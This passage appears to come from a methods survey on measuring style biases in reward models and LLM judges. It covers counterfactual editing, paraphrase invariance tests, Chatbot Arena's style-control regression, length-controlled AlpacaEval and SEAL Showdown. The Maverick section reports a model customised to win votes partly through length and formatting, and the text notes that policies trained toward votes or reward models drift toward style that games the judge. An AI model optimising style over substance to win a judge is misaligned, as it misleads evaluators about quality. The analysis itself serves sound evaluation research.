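RM-Bench varies length and markdown together, and its shorter versions also lose some content. In a counterfactual test, the tester edits one feature of a response, such as bold text, keeps everything else the same, and records how much the reward changes. The tester doesn't have to know which of two responses is better, so the method also works on an unseen generator without preference data.

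If $Y(1)$ is a response to prompt $X$ with the feature and $Y(0)$ is the same response without it, the feature's average effect on the reward $R$ is

$$a = \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))].$$

The hard part is making the two versions, because an edit often changes more than the tester intended.

### Removing bold, lists and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected responses to Chatbot Arena prompts from seven small open models. They picked responses that contained a given pattern, removed it, and checked how often a judge preferred the version that still had it. They made 200 pairs for each pattern and counted a tie as half a win, so a judge with no preference would score 50%, give or take about seven points.

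| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias, Llama 3 8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 21.0% |

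Zhang and colleagues treat only high win rates as bias. For example, they say that FsfairX shows no bias for emoji or exclamation marks. But a 15% win rate for emoji shows a strong bias against them, and a good response from an unseen generator that uses many emoji could lose for that reason alone.

A win rate, like accuracy, doesn't show how large an effect is, so the tester should also record the average change in reward and compare it with the usual reward gap between chosen and rejected responses.

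Results for FsfairX show why it is useful to edit responses instead of just sorting them. In the edited pairs, FsfairX usually preferred the version without exclamation marks, but sorting suggests the opposite preference. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split the pairs in RewardBench by which response had more exclamation marks. FsfairX was right 90.8% of the time when the better response had more and 71.1% when it had fewer. The two tests used different prompts, but a likely explanation is that exclamation marks in RewardBench tend to accompany something else that FsfairX rewards.

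Zhang and colleagues also measured how little training data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every pair containing the pattern from a version of UltraFeedback, then added back a few pairs in which the chosen response had the pattern and the rejected one was the same text without it. Adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the win rate from 57.5% to 88.0% for bold and from 51.0% to 77.5% for lists. A style-only baseline could easily miss a cue this rare because it would explain few of the labels, but the cue would still matter for a new generator that puts bold text in every response.

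### Why one rewrite isn't enough

Code can delete asterisks and exclamation marks, but changing length or tone usually takes a language model, which also adds traces of its own style. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ELI5, a set of Reddit answers. The reward model ArmoRM gave a reward of 0.117 to a short answer about the history of shooting games, written without capital letters. When GPT-4o made the answer longer, the reward rose to 0.155. But GPT-4o had also fixed the capitalization and grammar, so the increase can't be attributed to length alone.

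Their remedy is to have GPT-4o rewrite its own rewrite to make it short again. This short version scored 0.147. Both rewrites have GPT-4o's tidy prose, so the difference between them, 0.007, is a better estimate of the effect of length than the 0.038 from the single rewrite.

Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of response $y$ that has the feature, here extra length, and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that doesn't. For each response, RATE computes

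$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks the feature,}\\ R(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has it,}\end{cases}$$

and averages $\delta$ over all the responses. The original's reward never enters the calculation. In the eight randomly sampled ELI5 answers that Reber and colleagues print, four long and four short, the single rewrite gives an average length effect of 0.019 and RATE gives 0.002. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap between the methods is striking.

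RATE relies on two assumptions. The editor's side effects must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and the reward must be a sum in which those side effects have their own separate term. Suppose that the traits the editor tends to change, such as typos, contribute $v_1$ on average to the rewards of originals with the feature and $v_0$ to those without it. If half of the originals have the feature and the two groups are otherwise alike, the three possible methods give:

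| Method | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Compare originals with and without the feature | $a + (v_1 - v_0)$ |
| Compare each original with one rewrite | $a + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 - v_0)$ |
| RATE | $a$ |

A single rewrite therefore removes only half of this bias. Its direction depends on which group of original responses was sloppier.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a feature that should have no effect on the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One of these reviews got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, though it wasn't asked to, and the reward rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while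 RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from the first two methods moved further from zero, but RATE's stayed close to it.

Comparing original responses gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did on three real reward models, FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM. Reber and colleagues go somewhat too far in suggesting that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They told GPT-4o to change only the length, so RATE mostly measures the effect of wordiness, and a small average effect can result from rewarding padding on some prompts and penalising it on others. Their result still fits the view that longer responses often score higher because they have more content.

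The first assumption is also doubtful for length. Once GPT-4o has cut a fact from a long answer, it can only guess at that fact when it lengthens the answer again. RATE's estimates for originally long and originally short answers can therefore differ, and the tester should report them separately. The estimates also describe text that GPT-4o has rewritten, and a reward model may respond differently to the same change in another generator's prose.

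### Measuring tone

Tone is harder to isolate than formatting. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o switch responses between positive and negative sentiment, and RATE estimated a larger effect than comparing the original responses did. In ten printed examples from Anthropic's preference data, again scored by ArmoRM, the average RATE effect is about 0.020 in favour of positive sentiment, ten times the length effect in the ELI5 examples.

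However, many of these edits changed the meaning. One response listed what a degree in criminal justice enables people to do. GPT-4o made it negative by listing what the degree does not enable them to do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. In another response, the "popular choices" of vegetables became unpopular ones. A reward model that scored only accuracy should penalise both edits, so we can't attribute the sentiment figures purely to a preference for a cheerful tone.

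Zhang and colleagues ran cleaner tests by removing exclamation marks and openings such as "Sure", though these cover only a small part of tone. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured both features. OffsetBias and ArmoRM disfavoured both, and FsfairX and Zephyr each favoured one and disfavoured the other. A friendlier response therefore won't necessarily earn more reward, and a preference found in GPT-4's labels may not have carried over to a particular reward model.

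### Changes that should leave the ranking alone

Instead of measuring the effect of a chosen feature, a tester can make changes that shouldn't matter and see whether the ranking holds. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models. They usually changed both responses in the same way, so that any real loss of quality would affect both. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the change:

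| Change | Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 85% → 82% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% |
| Random wrong letters in 30% of words | 91% → 85% | 88% → 78% | 83% → 64% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 83% → 63% |
| Swapped answer formats in math | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% |

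The look-alike letters cause some of the largest losses, but these losses are weak evidence about style because no ordinary generator writes this way. People can't see the substitution, even though it gives a language model quite different tokens.

In a more relevant test, Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats in RewardBench's math pairs, where right and wrong solutions differ in whether they use LaTeX boxes or "# Answer" headings. Both Skywork models lost about 20 points, so they had partly relied on the format, although their accuracies of 73% and 71% were still well above chance. InternLM2's accuracy did not fall. Before the swap, it was within a point of the Skywork Llama model's, so ordinary test pairs would not have shown this difference between them.

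The losses under paraphrase are harder to explain. Llama 3 70B reworded the prompt and both responses. This may have reduced differences in wording that the reward model had used as a shortcut, but it may also have dropped a detail from the better response or corrected a mistake in the worse one. Wu and colleagues checked by hand whether the meaning was preserved, but only on a small scale. Because much of the generator signature survives paraphrasing, a reward model could pass this test and still rely on that signature.

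The changes also altered the ranking of reward models. Among the seven that score each response, the one with the best original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Even when accuracy did not fall much, the rewards often changed a lot, which could disrupt the training of a policy model.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, this cut the average accuracy loss across the changes from 16.6 points to 8.7, so the training evidently taught the model some general tolerance of unusual input. But the loss from paraphrasing, which the training was meant to reduce, fell only from 6.6 points to 6.4, and accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

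### Implicit reward models and paraphrase

How a reward model computes its score also affects how well it copes with new wording. An explicit reward model turns the prompt and response into a vector $h_{x,y}$, a list of numbers that summarises them, and multiplies it by learned weights $u$. An implicit reward model, such as a DPO model, uses the change in the response's probability from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ (usually the model before training) to the trained model $\pi$:

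$$r_{\mathrm{explicit}} = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle, \qquad r_{\mathrm{implicit}} = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares the two types after training on the same data with the same loss. In a controlled experiment, the explicit models ranked paraphrased responses perfectly and the implicit ones failed.

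A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data teach both types to prefer "Yes" to "No", and training adjusts only the last layer of each model. One training step of size $\eta$ then changes the reward gap between two paraphrases, "Sure" and "Never", by

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{explicit}} = \eta(1-p)\,\langle h_{\text{Sure}} - h_{\text{Never}},\; h_{\text{Yes}} - h_{\text{No}}\rangle, \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{implicit}} = 0,$$

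where $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that "Yes" wins. The explicit model learns to prefer "Sure" if its vectors for "Sure" and "Never" differ in roughly the same way as those for "Yes" and "No". In the implicit model, the last layer has separate weights for every token. The step changes the weights for "Yes" and "No" but leaves those for "Sure" and "Never" alone, so the two paraphrases stay tied. Real training adjusts all the layers, which lets some of the preference spread to other words, but the implicit model still depends more on the exact tokens it has seen.

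The paper also tests both types on ordinary preference data, using six language models with one to eight billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. The explicit models more often had the higher accuracy on paraphrased or translated test responses. On two math datasets and one code dataset, the implicit models did as well or better.

Another possible explanation is that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The paper tests this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Valid routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit models couldn't write a single valid route, but they recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models. So implicit models don't have to be good at writing answers to judge them.

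### Why DPO models could still do better on RM-Bench

The DPO models' slightly higher accuracy on RM-Bench's style-matched pairs is compatible with their weakness on paraphrases because the two tests change different things. A paraphrase changes the words but not the judgment. More than half of RM-Bench's prompts are math or code problems, which require a new judgment, and implicit models were also competitive on such problems in the newer experiments.

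Sensitivity to exact tokens may even help on RM-Bench's chat pairs. An implicit reward is the sum of contributions from each token, so if two responses begin with the same words, the contributions from those words cancel out in the reward gap. When the bad response is a copy of the good one with an error inserted, the gap comes entirely from the error and the text after it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the DPO models' advantage.

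The paraphrase result is probably the better guide to how well a reward model will transfer to unseen generators, because a new chat model mostly answers familiar kinds of question in unfamiliar words. The explicit reward model also did better in the response-shift experiment on UltraFeedback described at the start. There is less reason to avoid an implicit reward model if the new generator will mainly write math or code.

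### Checking the edits

A tester who edits responses has to show that the edits didn't change the content. For math and code, the tester checks the edited version against the answer key or reruns the unit tests. For other prompts, people who don't know the purpose of the edit can compare the claims in the two versions. Many of the sentiment edits would fail this check. The tester should discard pairs that fail before looking at the rewards, since discarding them afterwards makes it easy to keep only the pairs that support the expected result.

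The tester should then count the other features before and after the edit, since removing a list, for example, can also change the length and the number of paragraphs. Reversing the edit with a second rewrite helps to catch changes that nobody thought to count. When Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to switch the sentiment of responses in Anthropic's data and then switch it back, ArmoRM's rewards did not return to their original distribution, so the rewrites had changed something else that affected the rewards. Such changes are less of a problem when a model edits its own responses, as Llama did in the math test by Fein and colleagues.

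More than one language model should make the edits, preferably models from different families. GPT-4o made all the rewrites for RATE, and Llama 3 70B made the paraphrases for reWordBench, where five of the seven scoring models were built on Llama. If those models give Llama's prose higher rewards, a paraphrase will raise the reward of an unfamiliar generator's response more than that of a familiar one, which can change the ranking even though the meaning stays the same. If an effect keeps its sign and rough size when GPT-4o, Claude and Llama each make the edit, it is unlikely to come from any one editor's style. Code can make some changes, such as adding bold text, without introducing an editor's style.

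## Estimating the effect of style by regression, as Chatbot Arena does

Regression style control avoids the side effects of editing by leaving responses unchanged. It uses a large set of pairwise choices between responses that already vary in style, and jointly estimates how much each style difference affects the choice and how strong each generator is. Chatbot Arena introduced this correction for its ranking of language models in August 2024. A tester can run the same regression on a reward model's choices to find out whether length or markdown affects them more than it affects people's choices.

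### From votes to model strengths

On Chatbot Arena (whose operators have called themselves LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena), a user types a prompt, reads two responses without knowing which generators wrote them, and votes. The site calls each comparison a battle. It ranks generators by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the battles, with one fixed strength $\beta$ per generator instead of one reward per response. Generator A then beats generator B with probability $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$.

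LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang quoted earlier, sets this up as a logistic regression. Each battle $i$ has a list $X_i$ with one entry per generator: 1 for the generator on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for the others. The vector $\beta$ holds the generators' strengths, so $X_i^\top\beta$ is the left generator's strength minus the right's. With $Y_i = 1$ if the left response won and 0 if it lost, the regression finds the $\beta$ that minimises the average loss between $\sigma(X_i^\top\beta)$ and $Y_i$.

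Chatbot Arena publishes these strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. One unit of $\beta$ is about 174 points.

### Adding style to the regression

A generator with long, neatly formatted responses may win votes for that reason, and the regression above would credit those votes to its strength. LMSYS therefore added a list $Z_i$ of style differences between the two responses, with a coefficient $\gamma$ for each:

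$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma\!\left(X_i^\top\beta + Z_i^\top\gamma\right).$$

The regression estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together. Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If A's responses are usually longer and this accounts for 0.25 of the gap, the remaining 0.16 is the difference in strength, and A would win about 54% of battles at equal length.

LMSYS used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. It divided each difference by the sum of the two values,

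$$z = \frac{s_{\mathrm{left}} - s_{\mathrm{right}}}{s_{\mathrm{left}} + s_{\mathrm{right}}},$$

and then normalised the results so that the coefficients are comparable. The division makes a difference count in proportion to the size of the responses. A 520-token response against a 500-token one gives 20/1,020, or 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 20/60, or 0.33.

The ratio suits length better than markdown. If only one response has headers, $z$ has magnitude 1 whether that response has one header or twenty, so the feature mostly records which response uses headers at all. For length, the ratio treats 2,000 tokens against 1,000 the same as 40 against 20, though a reader might like the extra 20 tokens and dislike the extra 1,000.

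LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, then with only markdown and with only length:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning when the feature increases by one standard deviation. Between two equally strong generators, a response that is longer by one standard deviation wins with probability $\sigma(0.249)$, or about 56%, which is equivalent to a 43-point Elo advantage. The same increase in lists gives a win probability of 50.8%.

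The regression in the second row leaves out length, and its list coefficient is more than three times as large as in the first row. Responses with more lists also tend to be longer, so the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length. Similarly, the length coefficient in the first row can include some of the effect of any omitted variable correlated with length.

Suppose voters don't care about length, but each standard deviation of completeness adds 0.4 to a response's log-odds of winning. If completeness and length have a correlation of 0.6, a regression that omits completeness will give length a coefficient of about 0.24, close to the coefficient LMSYS found. LMSYS admits this problem, calls its analysis observational, and proposes randomised trials of length and markdown.

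### How the ranking changed

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With style control, they were seven places apart. The changes on difficult prompts were similar, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising to joint first and GPT-4o-mini falling from 4th to 11th. The May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro gained from the length control and lost from the markdown control, as expected of a model with short but heavily formatted responses.

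These jumps in rank overstate the changes in score. Several models could share a rank, and five shared sixth place before the correction, so a small drop in score could put a model behind several others at once. Arena now gives every model its own rank, with a range showing how high or low that rank could be given the uncertainty in all the scores.

The corrected $\beta$ still includes the effect of every stylistic habit that the four features miss, so it does not measure substance alone. Much of the generator signature remains after controlling for length and markdown.

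### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

A forerunner of this method was developed earlier in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length at first because people showed similar biases in the data they had studied. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, model builders could exploit the judge's preference for long responses far more than people would have tolerated. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length.

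For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, they fitted

$$P(m\text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is strength, $\ell$ is length, $d_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and $\psi$ allows each model to respond differently to that difficulty. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length adds little more than a large one. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over the 805 prompts with the length term set to zero. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the two models still turns a win rate of 30% into one of 70%.

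Each model has its own length coefficient $\phi_m$, whereas Chatbot Arena estimates one coefficient for all models. Separate coefficients can account for a model whose extra length is mostly useful, but a developer could exploit them by shortening the responses on which the model does badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to short length and correct for them. Dubois and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty on $\phi_m$, so that the regression attributes losses to the model's weakness first and to length only afterwards.

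To test the correction, they asked several models for concise, ordinary and very detailed responses:

| Model | Win rate: concise, standard, verbose | Length-controlled: concise, standard, verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, 15.7, 24.4 | 18.2, 25.3, 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0, 2.6, 2.9 | 4.5, 5.9, 6.8 |

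The swing shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and almost disappeared for Mixtral. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by being verbose, down from 15. Some of the remaining difference may be fair, since a model told to be brief can leave out useful material.

The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for the increase is borderline (p = 0.07). Arena had no style control at the time, so its votes reflected voters' preference for longer responses. The closer match after correction suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored length more strongly than the voters did, although it doesn't show that the voters had no such preference.

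### Tone, emoji and the Maverick episode

In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the Arena regression to tone and emoji. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, with instructions to ignore the subject and the user's messages. The coefficients, beside those for the older features, were:

| Feature | Coefficient | Feature | Coefficient |
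|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Headers | 0.029 | Positive | 0.015 |
| Lists | 0.020 | Neutral | −0.026 |
| Bold | 0.014 | Negative | −0.043 |
| Emoji | −0.004 | Very negative | −0.003 |

The effect of length had barely changed since the previous August and was still much larger than the others. Voters somewhat liked a cheerful tone and were nearly indifferent to emoji. In the editing tests, GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured emoji and the reward model FsfairX strongly disfavoured them. The slight difference in what the two methods measure is unlikely to explain such strong preferences.

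Raw win rates suggest a larger effect of tone than the coefficients do. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures don't control for response length or which model wrote the response, so they overstate the effect of enthusiasm if stronger or wordier models are also more cheerful. Very negative responses also beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who ask for an insult, as in "Roast me", and want a good one. The coefficients partly hide this pattern because each tone has only one, which averages such requests with all the others.

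With the extra controls, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. The Maverick model had already caused controversy that month. At its launch, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which differed from the model it released to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles and tightened the rules for submitting models.

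The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports consistently longer and more formatted responses in those battles, with frequent emoticons. According to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025), Meta's released version then entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

The fall to 32nd place doesn't measure the effect of style, because the two versions were different models and the customised one may also have been more helpful. Judging by the coefficients, the length and enthusiasm of its responses probably helped its ranking more than the emoji did. But the episode illustrates how a policy model trained towards votes, or towards a reward model that imitates them, moves to styles that were rare in the data used to estimate $\gamma$, where the estimated effects may no longer hold.

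### The present leaderboard and SEAL Showdown

Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, according to its announcement of a public archive of the rankings. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, labels the style-controlled text ranking of October 2026 as the default view. For the search ranking, however, Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry the default in August 2025, because style had different effects on answers based on web search than on ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

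Any single $\gamma$ is limited because it averages over prompts and assumes that each additional unit of style has the same effect on the log-odds. A judge that rewards length in general but penalises it in arithmetic, as several newer reward models seem to, could have a length coefficient near zero. Fitting a separate coefficient for each type of prompt would reveal this pattern, and sorting length differences into bins would show whether the effect levels off or reverses.

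The regression can control for influences other than style. In May 2026 Arena began counting battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. It found that voters in these battles favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns, so it added a feature to the regression for each preference. The company preference matches an earlier finding in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, that Gemini models did better in later rounds when another Gemini model had written the preceding response.

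Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard whose chat service occasionally asks users to compare their current model's response with another model's. Its regression controls for differences in token count and number of markdown elements, and also in loading time, which a reader of the finished text couldn't see. Without any controls, a response 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

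| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Controlling for Markdown helped o3 because its API often returned plain text, so some of o3's disadvantage came from how Scale AI connected to it. A tester who collects responses through such an API can create the same artefact.

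Voters also preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a wait with careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could be responsible. Models that reason before answering are slower, and their extended thinking helped on harder prompts. If slow responses are better for that reason, controlling for loading time hides some of the real difference in quality between models, as controlling for length can.

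### Running the regression on a reward model

To apply the method to a reward model, the tester keeps the battles, generators and style features, and replaces each human vote with the reward model's choice between the same two responses. Fitting the regression once to the human votes and once to the reward model's choices gives $\gamma_{\mathrm{human}}$ and $\gamma_{\mathrm{RM}}$. If the target is human preference, a larger coefficient for the reward model means it gives the cue too much weight.

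Replacing human votes with a reward model's choices needs some care because a reward model, unlike voters, is consistent. Given many pairs of equally good responses, voters might pick the longer one 56% of the time. A reward model with a slight preference for length scores the longer one higher every time, even if the rewards differ by only 0.01. Recording only which response won would therefore make the reward model's coefficients look far too large.

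The remedy is to use a probability in place of the vote,

$$p_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{left}} - r_{\mathrm{right}}}{\tau}\right),$$

with the scale $\tau$ chosen so that these probabilities predict the human votes as well as possible. The regression's loss is linear in the label. So if $p_i$ equalled the true share of people who would vote for the left response in every battle, the two fits would give the same coefficients, apart from chance. Differences in $\gamma$ then reflect differences in what the two judges reward.

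Ties need the same treatment in both fits. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each side. A label of one half is compatible with the probabilities $p_i$. A tester who uses plain wins and losses for the reward model should drop the tied battles, because they pull the human coefficients towards zero and a reward model hardly ever ties.

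Suppose the fits give a length coefficient of 0.45 for the reward model and 0.25 for the voters. In an otherwise even match, one standard deviation of extra length then raises the probability of preferring the longer response to 61% for the reward model and 56% for the voters. Unmeasured quality affects the difference of 0.20 less than it affects either coefficient, because useful content that comes with length raises both. The effect doesn't cancel entirely, because a reward model that often fails to detect missing content will get a lower length coefficient than the voters, even if length itself has the same effect on both.

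Testers can use loading time to check for hidden quality. A reward model's input doesn't include how long a response took, so loading time can't directly affect the reward. If it still gets a clear coefficient in $\gamma_{\mathrm{RM}}$, slow responses must differ in some way that affects the reward and that the other features don't capture. This check requires only the tester's own timings and the rewards, so outsiders can run it even though Scale AI doesn't share its votes with them.

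If the target is correctness, human votes are the wrong standard. On problems with an answer key, the tester can take pairs with one right and one wrong response and count the right one as the winner. The resulting $\gamma$ shows how well length and markdown predict correctness in those pairs. A reward model with coefficients much larger than these gives these features too much weight.

For an unseen generator, the tester refits both regressions on battles that include it. The reward model has a problem if the human coefficient on a style feature shrinks or changes sign while its own stays the same. If neither changes, the reward model's accuracy may be legitimate under a preference target, or the old cue may still happen to work. When the reward model gives the new generator a much higher strength $\beta$ than voters do, after controlling for style, it is responding to something other than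 the listed style features.

The regression needs a lot of data. In fairly even matches, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly $2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ battles, and it is larger when the features are correlated. With 2,000 battles, about the number released for Maverick, the 95% margin is ±0.09. That is narrow enough to detect the voters' preference for length but too wide to detect the effect of headers, whose coefficient is 0.024. Estimating the headers coefficient to within ±0.01 would take about 160,000 battles.

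LMArena has released about 140,000 conversations with votes from April to July 2025, along with the token and markdown counts used for style control. About 70% of votes on the newer version of the site are the first in their session, and analyzing only these avoids the influence of an earlier winning response. Arena also publishes its regression code as the open-source package Arena-Rank. Because the votes are public, a recent reward model may have been trained on them, in which case its coefficients could be closer to the voters' coefficients on this data than on new battles.

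### When each generator keeps to one style

The regression separates strength from style only if generators sometimes depart from their usual style. Suppose that generator $m$ always has the same amount $s_m$ of some feature, and that $Z$ is the plain difference between the two amounts. For a battle between A and B,

$$(\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma(s_A - s_B) = (\beta_A + \gamma s_A) - (\beta_B + \gamma s_B).$$

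Only the sums $\beta_m + \gamma s_m$ affect the predictions. Suppose A always has one more unit of style than B and leads by 0.5 in log-odds. A could be stronger by 0.5 with style worth nothing, or the two could be equally strong with style worth 0.5. Both explanations fit every battle equally well, and more votes wouldn't show which is right. LMSYS uses a ratio rather than a plain difference, so with three or more generators the regression would give a single answer, but which answer it gave would depend on the formula rather than on anything the voters did.

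Real generators vary the length of their responses enough for the regression to estimate the effect of length. Their use of headers varies less. Qiu and colleagues found that a model that uses headers for a given prompt nearly always uses them again for that prompt. The estimate of $\gamma$ for headers therefore depends on the minority of battles in which a generator departs from its usual use of headers, often because the prompt called for it. The regression may instead attribute a reward model's preference for headers to the strengths of the generators that use them.

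One check is to compute $\beta_{\mathrm{RM}} - \beta_{\mathrm{human}}$ for each generator and compare it with the generator's average use of headers. A clear association suggests that the reward model overrates headers even though its $\gamma$ looks normal. With 20 generators this is weak evidence, because the generators that use many headers may also come from one family or share other traits.

Collecting better data would help more than improving the regression formula. The tester can ask each generator to answer every prompt several times, with randomly assigned instructions to be brief or detailed and to use markdown or plain text. Each generator's responses then vary in style for reasons unrelated to the generator's strength. The instructions will also change some of the content, so the tester has to check these responses the same way as edited ones.

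## Comparing accuracy within one generator and across generators

When each generator has one consistent style, a regression can't separate the effect of a generator's style on its wins from the effect of its strength. Pairs of responses from the same generator avoid this problem, because a habit that appears in all of a generator's responses doesn't help identify the better one. A tester can therefore compare a reward model's accuracy on pairs from one unseen generator with its accuracy on pairs that mix responses from two unseen generators.

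Suppose a reward model is right on 61% of pairs from one generator and 78% of pairs from two different generators. The extra 17 points could come from style cues that differ between the two generators. They could also come from larger quality gaps, because two responses from one generator are likely to be close in quality, while responses from a strong and a weak generator can be far apart. If a reward model judged only content and its accuracy at a quality gap $g$ were $\sigma(g)$, it would reach 61% at a gap of 0.45 and 78% at a gap of 1.27, so quality gaps about three times as large would explain the whole difference.

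### Matching the pairs on quality

The tester can check this by sorting both sets of pairs by how far apart the two responses are in quality. Here are two invented outcomes with the same overall accuracy, for 1,000 pairs of each type:

| | One generator | Two generators, outcome 1 | Two generators, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close in quality | 840 pairs, 57% | 160 pairs, 57% | 500 pairs, 70% |
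| Far apart | 160 pairs, 82% | 840 pairs, 82% | 500 pairs, 86% |
| All | 61% | 78% | 78% |

In outcome 1, accuracy at a given quality gap doesn't depend on which generators wrote the responses, so the larger gaps explain all 17 points. In outcome 2, the reward model does better across generators even when the quality gap is the same. If 840 of the 1,000 cross-generator pairs had been close in quality, as in the first column, its accuracy would have been 72.6%. Larger quality gaps therefore explain about 5 of the 17 points, and something else explains the other 12.

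The tester can also match the pairs on length and markdown. If the 12 points disappear, those cues probably explain them. Any remaining difference may come from other parts of the generator signature, or from differences in quality that the tester's measure missed.

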